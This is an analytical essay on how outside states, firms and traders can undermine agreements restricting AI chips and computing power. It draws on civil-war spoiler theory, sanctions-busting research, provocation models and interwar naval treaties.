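# Third-party spoilers and agreements on AI chips and computing power

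## What a third-party spoiler is

A third-party spoiler is a state, firm or group outside an agreement whose conduct defeats or seriously weakens it. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them, according to the summary of the indictment in the technical paper *5G CATS* (2026). The servers contained chips from the American company Nvidia. The rule at issue is American, and Malaysia and Singapore, the countries on the alleged route, had no part in writing it.

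An export control is a law that bans the sale of listed goods to certain buyers or countries, or requires a licence for such sales. Since October 2022 the United States has imposed a series of these controls on advanced AI chips. *5G CATS* points out that they govern sales and do not verify where a chip ends up. A chip's second and third sales may therefore take place abroad, among people who never dealt with the original seller.

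A compute limit restricts use instead. "Compute" is the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems, and the simplest limit, which Finke (2026) considers in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is a ceiling on how much of it anyone may use to train an AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists several possible units for the ceiling, including the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), operations per second (FLOP/s), and total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export rules, on which an Nvidia H100 scores roughly 16,000. The choice of unit matters for outsiders because a cluster with half as many chips can reach the same total in twice the time. A developer with a small cluster can therefore exceed a ceiling in FLOP by training for longer, while staying well under one in FLOP/s.

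Someone must also decide which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* covers specialised AI accelerators and leaves out consumer graphics cards, but the Earthmade indictment lists two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, alongside data-centre chips. Finke expects better training data and algorithms to keep improving AI even under a ceiling on compute.

Outsiders can weaken three kinds of arrangement built from these tools.

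A restraint agreement commits rivals to hold back together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the advance towards AI far beyond human ability. Each wants assurance that the other, and everyone else, is holding back too. Finke imagines China and the NATO members signing a compute limit while some weaker but still capable states stay out. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such international proposals were still only concepts or in early negotiation in April 2026.

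Under a common supplier policy, producing countries agree to withhold a good from certain buyers, who do not have to sign anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips.

In the remaining arrangement, which is hardly an agreement, one state imposes its own controls, but they work only if others help. Belfield notes that the American chip controls rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, all important producers. A foreign government that never agreed to help breaks no promise by declining, but it can still leave many gaps in the controls.

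### Spoilers in civil wars

This use of the word "spoiler" comes from the study of civil wars. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (1997) applied it to leaders and parties who see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power, worldview and interests, and who "use violence to undermine attempts to achieve it". In a later chapter with the same title, Stedman (2000) added that "Peace processes create spoilers". He meant this partly as a matter of definition, since the rebels, bandits and terrorists in a war are not spoilers until at least two of the warring parties have publicly committed to a settlement.

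Spoilers can be inside or outside a settlement. An inside spoiler signs the agreement but fails to carry out key obligations. It tends to work by stealth, complying enough to appear to act in good faith but not so much that it weakens its own army. Outside spoilers, whom the negotiators have excluded or who have excluded themselves, more often use open violence, such as murdering moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks. Rwanda had both kinds in 1993 and 1994. President Habyarimana signed the Arusha Accords and then stalled on them, while the CDR, a Hutu extremist movement, attacked the accords from outside. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to pressure Habyarimana. In Stedman's account, the threat worked on him but emboldened the CDR.

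He also sorted spoilers by what they want, because he thought the right response depends on it:

- A *limited* spoiler has bounded goals, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power or security for its followers, though it may make heavy sacrifices for them. Stedman's response is inducement: give it what it demands, so far as the other parties can accept the price.
- A *greedy* spoiler has goals that grow when costs and risks are low and shrink when they are high. Concessions alone whet its appetite, and force alone ignores the security needs that even a greedy party has. Stedman proposes socialization, a long effort in which outside powers set norms of acceptable conduct, reward and punish by those norms, and try to persuade.
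- A *total* spoiler wants exclusive power and does not change its mind. Concessions strengthen it, and it calls the bluff of anyone who merely threatens. That leaves defeat by force, or what Stedman calls the "departing train": the peace process goes ahead at a set time with or without the spoiler, while its guardians protect those on board and cut the spoiler off from money and weapons.

Stedman compared the scheme with five cases from the 1990s, and the outcomes of all five fit it. Inducement and socialization worked with the limited spoiler, RENAMO in Mozambique, which became a parliamentary party. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, a total spoiler, lost strength after the peace process went ahead without it, a strategy Stedman calls the "departing train". Inducement failed with two greedy spoilers, one of them UNITA, which went back to war in Angola in 1992, and some 300,000 people died. The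 threat of withdrawal failed against the CDR.

The evidence doesn't support so close a fit. Stedman used the same cases to refine the theory, called his findings provisional, and had to classify each group by his own reading of its intentions. The greedy type is especially hard to identify, because a party whose aims change with what it stands to lose can look like a limited spoiler one year and a total spoiler the next.

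### What changes between states

Schweller and Pu (2011), in *After Unipolarity*, applied the term "spoiler" to whole states, asking whether emerging powers would become "supporters, spoilers, or shirkers" in a future international order. Scholars of civil war had already broadened the definition. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, counted as spoilers actors who use "violence or other means", including foreign states, diaspora groups and multinational corporations far from the fighting. In the same volume, Roger Mac Ginty used the case of Northern Ireland to argue that spoiling can also be unintentional.

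Both extensions are necessary for agreements about technology. The definition can't require violence, because an outsider can damage such an agreement by selling chips or issuing a building permit. It also has to allow for other motives. Stedman's spoilers want the settlement to fail, or at least to change in their favour, whereas a trader who sells forbidden chips at a premium weakens the ban but earns that premium only while the ban holds.

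Stedman's remedies therefore need to be adapted. His "departing train" strategy, which is to go ahead without the spoiler, punishes a rebel army that wants a place in government. But a supplier whose competitors have all agreed to stop selling can gain business by staying out. The strategy threatens such an outsider only if the members have something it needs, which is the idea behind Belfield's plan to restrict chips for those who stay out. Peace processes also usually have a custodian, in the 1990s mostly the United Nations, which at least formally stands above the parties. In the draft superintelligence treaty, by contrast, the United States and China are themselves the first members of the governing council.

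Three other figures are easy to confuse with the spoiler, and each calls for different treatment.

A free rider benefits from other people's restraint without giving anything up. If the leading powers agreed to a halt that lowered a danger to all of humanity, a country with no advanced AI industry would be a free rider. Such a country may want the agreement to last for ever. It becomes a spoiler only if it undermines the restraint, for instance by renting out data centres to developers who are escaping the limit.

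A hold-out stays outside an agreement to get better terms for signing, and stops holding out once it gets them. Stedman touches on this when he asks whether an outsider uses violence to force its way into the talks or to break the commitment of those already there. Granting a hold-out better terms risks encouraging other outsiders to refuse too.

A party that cheats on an agreement it has joined is what Stedman calls an inside spoiler, and much of the writing on AI agreements is about such parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the race as one between two states or blocs and examines which type of agreement would give the first defector the smallest advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as a way for one party to gain confidence that the other is following the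 rules. In many of its methods, the monitored party makes a claim about its activities and grants access to let others check it. An outsider has made no claim and has no obligation to grant access, so verification could work perfectly between the signatories and still miss what the outsider does.

A single transaction can involve both kinds of actor. The Californian seller was subject to American law, so if the indictment is right, he broke a rule that applied to him. Whoever received the servers in Malaysia and Singapore and sent them on may have been in a quite different legal position.

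### Three ways to spoil

The most familiar way for a third party to undermine an agreement is to supply or host what it restricts. An outside producer can *backfill* by selling the buyer its own version of the goods that others withhold. Traders can arrange *diversion*, the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or use that the rules forbid, often by *transshipment* through an intermediate country. A company can also provide computing power without shipping chips to the customer, by installing them lawfully in a *host state* and letting a customer elsewhere use them over a network (*remote access*).

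An outsider can also build up its own capability until the signatories no longer feel safe holding back. Finke's representative reason for leaving a compute agreement is that a non-signatory that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, putting it roughly level with the leaders. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months and the signatories should have time to stay ahead. This reasoning assumes that they cannot reliably predict or prevent the build-up. With good monitoring of large data centres, they might see it coming much earlier.

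The limit makes it easier for an outsider to catch up because it holds the leaders at a fixed level, and a lower level takes fewer chips to reach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a related argument that in a pause between two leading powers, compute keeps growing while both comply, so if one cheated, its secret advance would reach the frozen frontier sooner. The same should hold for a third country that openly keeps buying chips, although the paper's argument covers only the two powers. A third country could do this without opposing the agreement, simply because it wants a strong AI industry.

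The last way is to provoke distrust between the parties. In civil wars this can be deliberate, as when extremists time a massacre to wreck a round of talks. Karin Aggestam, in a chapter of Newman and Richmond's volume, explains that this works because continued violence seems to prove that the other side has not changed, which confirms each side's existing image of the enemy. An outsider to a compute agreement might do the same with forged evidence of a secret data centre. Outsiders could also provoke distrust by accident. If private smugglers moved chips into one signatory's territory, the other might well mistake the shipments for government policy.

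### The objection to the word

"Spoiler" is a loaded term in ordinary speech, and much of the later literature objects to it. Newman and Richmond warn that the label may reflect a political agenda that either extends the conflict or serves the interests of third parties, and that peace processes are not always fair to everyone they affect. They regard spoiling as a matter of "tactics, not actors", since every party has the potential for it. They add in *Peace Building and Spoilers* (2006) that a group labelled a spoiler may have rational objections to the terms and may be trying to make the process fairer.

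In *The 'Spoiler' Concept, Conflict and Politics*, a paper from a March 2010 seminar at the British Foreign Office, Shepherd concludes that officials should use "spoiling" as a verb and avoid the noun "spoiler". He considers total spoilers extremely rare, and he suspects that governments use the label when they don't want to admit that they have backed a flawed process. RENAMO, for example, went from being "bandits" to being a political party.

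The objection applies at least as strongly to technology. The draft superintelligence treaty gives the first seats on its council to two countries and recommends keeping the number of parties small for flexibility. Finke expects signatories to press other states to join. A government pressed to obey a ceiling it had no say in setting has a real grievance, and so does one whose industry cannot buy chips because of a rivalry between other countries.

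The conduct may still do damage. Trade records can often show whether an outsider's sales undo a control, even when people disagree about whether the control was just. Newman and Richmond call spoiling a normal part of a peace process, but if every hard bargain counted, the term would be too broad to be useful. They count a strategy as spoiling when it calls into question the integrity of the framework as a final outcome.

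Here, a spoiler is any actor whose conduct defeats or seriously weakens an agreement, and a third party, or outsider, is an actor that the agreement does not bind. Neither term implies that the agreement deserved to survive. Each case needs separate evidence of whether the actor intended the harm or caused it as a side effect of seeking profit. A country does not become a spoiler merely by refusing to copy another's export controls, but it does if its sales then defeat those controls, even if it acted within its rights.

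## Why outsiders spoil agreements and who does it

Most outsiders who undercut a trade restriction do it for money, and the restriction creates the opportunity. When the usual suppliers stop selling to a country, buyers there compete for fewer goods and the price rises. Anyone still willing to sell collects the higher price. An outsider therefore gains more as more suppliers comply, and gains the most when it is the only seller left.

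The best evidence comes from economic sanctions, which are limits one government (the sender) puts on trade with another country (the target) to change its behaviour. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, an essay for Cato Unbound, the political scientist Bryan Early describes how firms in third countries take over trade that the sender's companies have had to give up. These firms face less competition, and buyers in the target country pay them a premium.

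Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes one such trade, between Iran and Dubai in the United Arab Emirates. The United States has had sanctions on Iran since 1979. Many American and Iranian firms went to Dubai in the 1990s to keep doing business with each other. Washington kept tightening the sanctions, but this seemed to raise Emirati profits while adding little pressure on Iran.

The trade could also be legal where it took place. In spring 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. Iran then sold natural gas to Turkey for lira, kept the lira in Turkish banks and bought gold with it, because international sanctions did not cover gold. After direct shipments to Iran attracted bad publicity, the gold went through Dubai. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Couriers carried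 most of it as hand luggage, and Emirati customs rules allowed each courier up to fifty kilograms a visit.

### When punishment deters a seller

A seller who cares only about money will break a restriction when

G > pL

where G is the gain from the sale, p is the probability of punishment and L is the loss if punishment comes. To deter the seller, the enforcer has to raise p or L until pL exceeds G.

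A seller's incentive to resell restricted goods depends heavily on what it has to lose. Suppose a hypothetical distributor can make $150 million by reselling them, but would lose $2 billion in lawful business if the enforcing government cut it off. Reselling is profitable on average as long as the probability of punishment is below 150/2,000, or 7.5%. If other suppliers then comply more strictly and the gain doubles to $300 million, the break-even probability rises to 15%, so the government must punish twice as large a share of offenders to deter this distributor.

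Now suppose a shell company, set up for this one deal, has only $20 million at stake. Even certain punishment would not deter it from a gain of $150 million. If the enforcer could also confiscate the proceeds, the company would stand to lose $170 million, and a probability of punishment above about 88% would deter it, but that is a very high rate for any customs service to reach. An enforcer may do better to look for someone else in the deal with more to lose, such as the bank that handles the payment or the manufacturer that sold the goods.

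The condition assumes that sellers are indifferent to risk. A large company that fears for its whole business may give up a profitable sale even when punishment is much less likely than the condition requires.

There is some evidence that penalties work on such companies. Early and Peterson (2022), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, studied penalties imposed between 2003 and 2015 by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces American sanctions. They found that American trade with sanctioned states fell after the penalties. But this result concerns American firms, which have assets within the Treasury's reach and are not third parties. Their companion study, *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, examines trade between sanctioned states and other countries. It argues that this trade also declines as American penalties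 become more frequent and severe, because firms often avoid even permitted business with a sanctioned country. However, a shell company with nothing to protect has no reason to be so careful.

### The firm gains and the state takes the blame

So far the seller has been a company deciding for itself, but diplomatic pressure usually falls on the company's government. The government gets some tax revenue and the goodwill of its business owners, while the company keeps most of the profit. If the sender retaliates against the whole country, the government and everyone else there share the loss, so the company has little reason to count it in its own L.

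A government in this position could stop the trade, but its own traders would object. Early argues that private firms do most of this kind of sanctions-busting and that governments often protect them. When the profits are large, commercial interests can outweigh a government's foreign-policy reasons for helping the country that imposed the sanctions.

The sender also has much to lose by punishing a useful partner. In *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, Golub (2020) questions for this reason whether the American threats of 2018 and 2019 against countries that traded with Iran were credible. Iran's largest oil customers were also working with the United States on security and diplomatic matters unrelated to Iran. Those governments would have lost a lot if punished (L was large), but they could reasonably think punishment was unlikely (p was small).

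Early adds that success against one country may not last, since others are often waiting to take over its trade. He concludes that disrupting sanctions-busters tends to do the United States more harm than good. There are exceptions. Washington eventually won the European Union's cooperation against Iran, and some cooperation from the Emirates.

### Provoking distrust

An outsider that wants an agreement to collapse needs the parties to stop trusting each other, and a single incident may be enough. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) uses a game-theoretic model to examine when extremist violence ends a peace process. In the model, moderates on two sides negotiate without being sure that the other side is sincere, and the violence exploits that uncertainty.

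Their main finding is that extremists are most likely to succeed when the side under attack thinks the other side's moderates are strong. Strong moderates ought to be able to control the extremists in their own ranks, so an attack suggests that they chose not to. If the moderates look weak, the attack might have happened even if they were sincere.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a government puts the probability that its partner is trustworthy at 0.7. An untrustworthy partner would commit or permit a violation with probability 0.8. A trustworthy partner with strong control over its own people would suffer one with probability 0.2, and a trustworthy partner with weak control would suffer one with probability 0.6. Then a violation occurs, and the government updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

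- If the partner has strong control, trust falls to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37.
- If the partner has weak control, trust falls to (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.42/0.66, or about 0.64.

If the government withdraws from the agreement once trust drops below one half, it would withdraw after one violation when the partner has strong control, but only after three when the partner has weak control, assuming the violations are independent.

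Strong control also has a benefit. If the same period passes without a violation, trust in the strong partner rises to about 0.90, while trust in the weak one rises to only 0.82. A partner with a reputation for control therefore gains more trust when there are no violations and loses more when there is one.

Trust in this sense is only a belief about a partner's intentions. A government may remain fairly sure that its weak partner is sincere and still leave the agreement, because a partner that cannot control its own territory may be unable to deliver what it promised. Weak control protects an agreement from one kind of sabotage but doesn't make it more effective.

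The model was built for extremists within one of the negotiating sides. When the spoiler is a true outsider, the effect on trust depends on whether the other party thinks its partner could have prevented the incident. If investigators prove that smugglers from a third country acted entirely beyond the partner's control, the violation was equally likely whether or not the partner was trustworthy, so trust should stay at 0.7. Without such proof, a government known for its tight hold over its companies and borders would struggle to convince anyone that a smuggling ring had escaped its notice.

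### Manipulating two rivals

Proving who was responsible for a provocation may not always stop it from working. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, describes one that works even though everyone knows who is behind it and what that person wants.

The leaders of two countries, A and B, each choose a hawkish action, such as an arms build-up, or a dovish one. Each leader's payoff depends on both choices:

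| Own choice | Opponent is hawkish | Opponent is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −c | μ − c |
| Dovish | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's own cost of being hawkish, which the other leader cannot see. The benefit of being more aggressive than the opponent is μ, and d is the harm from being caught unprepared by an aggressive one. If a leader thinks that the opponent will be hawkish with probability p, the net gain from choosing the hawkish action is

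μ − c + (d − μ)p

When d is larger than μ, the fear of being dovish against a hawkish opponent outweighs the temptation to get ahead of a dovish one, so each side's aggression makes aggression more attractive to the other. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*. Suppose d = 10 and μ = 4. A leader whose cost is below 4 is always hawkish, and one whose cost is above 10 is always dovish. A leader with a cost of 7 is a moderate, who turns hawkish if the chance of facing a hawkish opponent exceeds one half.

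The third player is an extremist with influence in country A who knows the true cost facing A's leader. The extremist wants A to be aggressive and B to stay peaceful, but can only send a public message. Baliga and Sjöström give Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 as a possible real example.

The extremist sends the provocative message only when A's leader is what Baliga and Sjöström call a "weak moderate", someone who would otherwise be dovish but can be frightened into aggression. B's leader knows this and takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish. B then turns hawkish too, unless its leader is dovish in all circumstances. A's leader foresees this and turns hawkish out of fear. Each leader's expectation of the other is correct, and both end up worse off than they would be without the extremist.

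The extremist does damage even by staying silent, because B's leader then learns that A's leader is not a weak moderate. Weak moderates would have kept the peace had there been no extremist, so ruling them out makes B more suspicious of A, which in turn gives A more to fear from B.

An agreement to ignore provocations would not reassure either leader. Each wants the other to be peaceful whatever he plans to do himself, so an appeal for calm is no evidence of his own intentions. A leader who fails to react may also look weak at home. If hitting back is popular enough, and some technical conditions hold, the game's only equilibrium is one in which the provocation works.

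The power to provoke has limits that matter for outsiders, and the first is the nature of the rivalry. If μ is larger than d, each leader backs down when the other gets tougher, so a warmonger in A who provoked B would only frighten A's leader into being peaceful. A pacifist, however, can manipulate such a conflict, for example by holding a peace rally that makes B more aggressive and so leads A to back down.

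Provocation also works only if A's leader can be persuaded. Political insiders may know whether this is so, but a foreign outsider often will not. Baliga and Sjöström find that an uninformed extremist is more likely to gain from provocation when tension is already high. When tension is low, provocation may backfire by making B hawkish while A stays peaceful, which is the worst outcome for the extremist. Expense or risk does not by itself stop a provocateur unless it is too great.

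Baliga and Sjöström's account of India and Pakistan shows how extremists might gain from provoking a conflict. After September 2001, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups at home. In December, militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency, attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilized for war, and Musharraf moved his troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which relieved the pressure on the militants.

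One such episode is consistent with the model, but it is not evidence of how often provocation works. It is also not always clear which kind of rivalry two countries are in. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in which Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on the Palestinians or may even have deterred them. If so, the two sides of a conflict may respond differently to aggression.

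### Who undercuts sanctions

There is far more data on outsiders who trade with sanctioned countries. In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early (2009) used 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 to test a realist theory, which explains sanctions-busting by security interests, against a liberal theory, which explains it by commercial interests within each country. The results favoured the liberal theory. Surprisingly, close allies of the country imposing sanctions were also more likely than other states to undercut them.

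Early argues that firms trading with a sanctioned country are safer in a country allied with the United States, which values its allies and hesitates to punish them. The Emirates' trade on Iran's behalf accelerated after they formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. *Busted Sanctions*, Early's study of 96 American sanctions cases from 1950 to 2002, names Britain, Canada and Japan as typical of the countries most likely to trade with sanctioned countries in this way. All three are democratic allies with large, competitive economies.

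Early separates these traders from a much rarer group, governments that support the target with foreign aid. Unlike trade, which can pay for itself, aid costs the giver money, so a government needs a strong political reason to provide it. He expected aid-givers to need spare resources as well, and to have no practical way of helping through trade. Soviet support for Cuba met all these conditions, and so did Venezuela's under Hugo Chávez. China's aid to Cuba after the Cold War did not quite fit, because China also had a thriving trade with the island.

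In his Cato Unbound essay, Early estimates that a single major trading partner of this kind makes American sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year, and that a rise of around $230 million in the target's foreign aid makes success about 9% less likely. These are statistical associations from a limited number of cases, and countries that expect to outlast the sanctions may also find it easier to attract partners.

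Golub disputes several of these findings, including the one about allies. His main criticism is that countries allied with the United States may already trade more than others, in which case their trade with Cuba is not evidence of sanctions-busting. Canada, for example, had a defence pact with the United States at least ten years before Washington imposed sanctions on Cuba in 1960. The right test is whether the alliance makes a bigger difference to trade once sanctions are in force.

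Golub tested this with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the barriers between them. His data covered 71 countries that the United States had sanctioned and their trade with 199 other states between 1950 and 2006. He found no ally effect for 1950–1991, almost the same period as Early's 77 cases.

The effect did appear after the Cold War. For a country that did 1% of its trade with the target, a defence pact with the United States raised exports to the target by about 17% in normal times and about 49% under sanctions. There was no similar effect on imports from the target. Early's paradox therefore still holds for recent decades, but mainly for allies' exports.

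Golub also found that the target's allies did not help it. During the Cold War, they traded less with it than usual once sanctions began. American power did little to deter states from undercutting the sanctions, and after the Cold War relatively weak states were, if anything, more inclined to do so.

His results have weaknesses too. He had to analyse the two periods separately, so he could not formally compare them. With a different statistical method, the ally effect after the Cold War held for exports but not for total trade. He also acknowledges that trade may lead to alliances rather than the other way round.

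Another recent study, *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, suggests that the kind of alliance matters. Among countries that host American troops, larger and longer deployments were associated with less sanctions-busting, but only where there was also a formal defence pact. Without a pact, deployments did little to restrain sanctions-busting and were sometimes associated with more of it. An ally that relies heavily on American protection may have less political cover than Early's theory implies.

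Most outsiders are not spoilers. Nisticò and colleagues found that countries bordering a sanctioned state lose trade on average, although trade increased in some of their case studies. Ahmad and Phillips (2026), in *Measuring and Understanding Unexplained Trade*, studied trade that a gravity model cannot explain and found substantially less of it between two countries when only one was under international sanctions. Both results are compatible with Early's theory that a target concentrates its business on the few partners that can replace lost trade most cheaply. Those few can therefore defeat sanctions that most of the world respects, and an average across all outsiders could easily hide them.

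All of this research also covers only sanctions that governments chose to impose. A government that expects outsiders to replace the lost trade may never impose sanctions, so the data may be missing the worst cases of spoiling.

### From sanctions to agreements

This evidence applies most directly to agreements among suppliers to withhold a good from certain buyers. An outsider that sells to those buyers is in much the same position as a trader in Dubai. Most of the studies, however, count all trade, or at least all exports, while a technology control covers a short list of sensitive goods. A sanctioned economy needs a steady flow of ordinary supplies, but a weapons programme may need only one shipment.

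Countries that bust sanctions in ordinary trade may also behave differently when the goods are sensitive. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* (2021) examined trade since the Cold War in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It found that third parties exported fewer of these goods to countries under relevant American sanctions. This could be consistent with Golub's finding about allies, since an allied country might sell more cars to the target while holding back its machine tools. The dual-use result is more relevant to technology agreements than Golub's, and more encouraging, though a fall in recorded exports does not rule out smuggling.

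AI chips also differ in how many countries could spoil an agreement. Early's warning that others will replace any sanctions-buster makes sense for gold or consumer goods, which many countries can provide. Few countries can produce the most advanced chips, so a supplier agreement has fewer producers to worry about, but losing any one of them does more harm. This limit on numbers doesn't apply to resale, because a trader doesn't need a factory to resell chips.

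Sanctions are a poor guide to agreements in which rivals limit themselves. An outsider may have no deprived buyer to supply and might instead profit from hosting work that the members have forbidden at home. The models of provocation are more useful here, because the agreement depends on what each rival believes about the other. Political cover for allies could also be more dangerous. If one party declined to punish an ally that was undercutting the limits, the other might take this as a sign that the first party was cheating.

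## Arms treaties and the powers left outside them

Negotiators of arms treaties have often had to plan for outsiders that build up their own forces. They have used an *escalator clause*, which lets the parties exceed their limits if an outsider's build-up requires it. Two other clauses address the risk that a party will arm an outsider itself. In a *non-circumvention clause*, the parties promise not to evade the limits through other states. A stricter *no-transfer clause* forbids them to hand over the limited weapons at all.

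### The escalator clause of 1930

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. In London in 1930 the same five powers tried to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. France and Italy could not settle their rivalry in the Mediterranean, so they signed the rest of the new treaty but stayed out of these limits, which make up its Part III. The other three accepted ceilings for the end of 1936, set out in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a transcription of the treaty:

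| Tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers (both classes) | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

This left Britain with limits on its smaller warships while its neighbours France and Italy had none. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), an editorial, the three powers added Article 21 as an afterthought, mainly because Franco-Italian rivalry was almost certain to endanger Britain in the Mediterranean. The article works in four steps:

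1. A party concludes that new construction by a power outside Part III has "materially affected" its national security. Its own opinion is enough.
2. It notifies the other two parties, stating the increase it needs in each category of ship and the reasons.
3. It may then make the increase, with no waiting period and no vote.
4. The other two may make a proportionate increase in the same category, whether or not the outsider threatens them, and all three consult about the situation.

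Sir Thomas Inskip, a British minister, told Parliament in May 1936 that no tribunal existed to decide whether a party was entitled to use the article (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 May 1936*, 1936).

Two months later Britain used it, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers above its ceiling of 150,000 tons. The United States said it would "very reluctantly" do the same. Most British destroyers dated from the First World War and were due for scrapping, and the Herald put the number of replacements at 27 for 117 old ships. Meanwhile, European powers outside Part III had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, which destroyers are meant to hunt.

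Japan's proportionate share was about 28,000 tons of destroyers (40,000 × 105,500/150,000). According to *Old Naval Vessels*, a September 1936 newspaper report on Papers Past, Japan's reply proposed to keep only 11,059 tons of destroyers and another 15,598 tons of submarines. Britain had raised its limit to protect itself against submarines, and one result was that Japan, a party to the treaty, wanted more submarines.

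The United States objected because Article 21 allowed matching increases only in the category the first party had named. But Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported in a telegram (State Department file *500.A15A3/1817*) that British officials did not find the old submarines "very alarming". As a way out, Washington suggested in December that Japan invoke Article 21 itself.

Japan agreed, citing the needs of national defence "in the present international situation". Turner and Dooman recorded the American answer in *500.A15A3/1857*, a State Department memorandum of 17 December: Japan was the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines. On the same day the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, announced that Britain would use the article again to keep five old cruisers because of the "deterioration of the general international situation" (Hansard, *HC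 Deb 17 December 1936*, 1936).

Neither government cited new ships built by a country outside the treaty, the only ground for invoking Article 21. Within six months, a clause meant for a specific danger was being used as a general permission. But little was at stake, because the limits were due to expire two weeks later, the ships were old, and Hoare assured Parliament that nobody's building programme would change. Parties with more to lose might have insisted on the clause's wording.

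It's also doubtful that the outsiders were the real cause of all three increases. According to the Herald, few people could doubt that the American and Japanese decisions had more to do with each other, and with Japan's plans in Asia, than with submarines in Europe. If so, France and Italy gave the parties an occasion to do what at least two of them already wanted. The clause then spread the effects of a Mediterranean problem to the Pacific.

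### From the Deutschland to the Richelieu

Article 21 did not cover battleships. The United States, Britain and Japan had agreed in the same treaty not to start any new ones before 1937. France and Italy could still build some under the Washington rules, but were in no hurry to spend the money until Germany changed their minds.

Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty, but the Treaty of Versailles limited its larger warships to 10,000 tons. In 1929 Germany began building the Deutschland, the first of three "pocket battleships" officially within that limit. They carried 11-inch guns, far heavier than a cruiser's, and at 26 knots could outrun most battleships. The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* described the ship as a shock to the French and Italian admiralties, which had to reconsider their whole policy.

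According to *Pocket Battleships*, an October 1932 report in Papers Past, France had no ship that could both catch the Deutschland and fight it. One French senator suggested giving up a planned 23,000-ton ship if Germany would scrap the Deutschland and build no more like it. Instead, France laid down the Dunkerque, a ship of about 26,500 tons with 13-inch guns, in December 1932.

Italy answered in October 1934 with the Littorio, which had 15-inch guns and officially displaced 35,000 tons. France then began the Richelieu, also with 15-inch guns, in 1935, so in six years a 10,000-ton ship had led to 35,000-ton ones. Germany built two 26,000-ton ships, and Papers Past's *Naval Strength*, a July 1935 report, quoted a naval writer who called them "obviously a reply" to the Dunkerque and its sister ship.

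Most of this was legal. Hansard's *HC Deb 19 March 1935* (1935) records the First Lord telling MPs who asked about the planned French ship that France had never ratified the London treaty and was within its Washington rights, which allowed it 175,000 tons of new battleships in total and 35,000 per ship. The Littorio did break the rules, since it actually displaced over 40,000 tons, but that was cheating by a party to the treaty rather than by an outsider.

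Germany wanted a stronger navy, and the damage to the treaty system looks like a side effect. The chain also shows a kind of harm that an escalator clause can't address. France and Italy had voluntarily been building less than the treaty allowed, until Germany's ship ended that restraint. They were still below the treaty's limits, so they could build more without needing permission to exceed them.

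### Japan and the 45,000-ton limit

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 after the other powers refused it a fleet equal to theirs. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it in March. Norman Davis (1936), the chief American delegate, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that the treaty had two "regrettable but unavoidable" omissions: Japan and Italy had not signed, and the treaty did not reduce or continue the limits on total tonnage. It mainly limited the size and guns of each ship and required the parties to tell one another about planned construction.

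The 1936 naval treaty's limit on guns depended on Japan. Article 4, as transcribed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, barred battleships from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 14 inches. But the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other party to the Washington Treaty failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Britain prepared an appeal to Tokyo to accept 14 inches. The draft, described in the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5/851a*, also asked Japan to do nothing that would make other powers escalate and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan did not agree, and its refusal was enough to raise the limit.

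The negotiators wrote a stricter escalator clause for larger departures than the one of 1930. Article 25 applied only if a non-party had actually authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the size or gun limits. A party that wanted to respond had to notify the others of the exact departure it proposed, and all of them had to consult to keep departures to a minimum. After three months, each party was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

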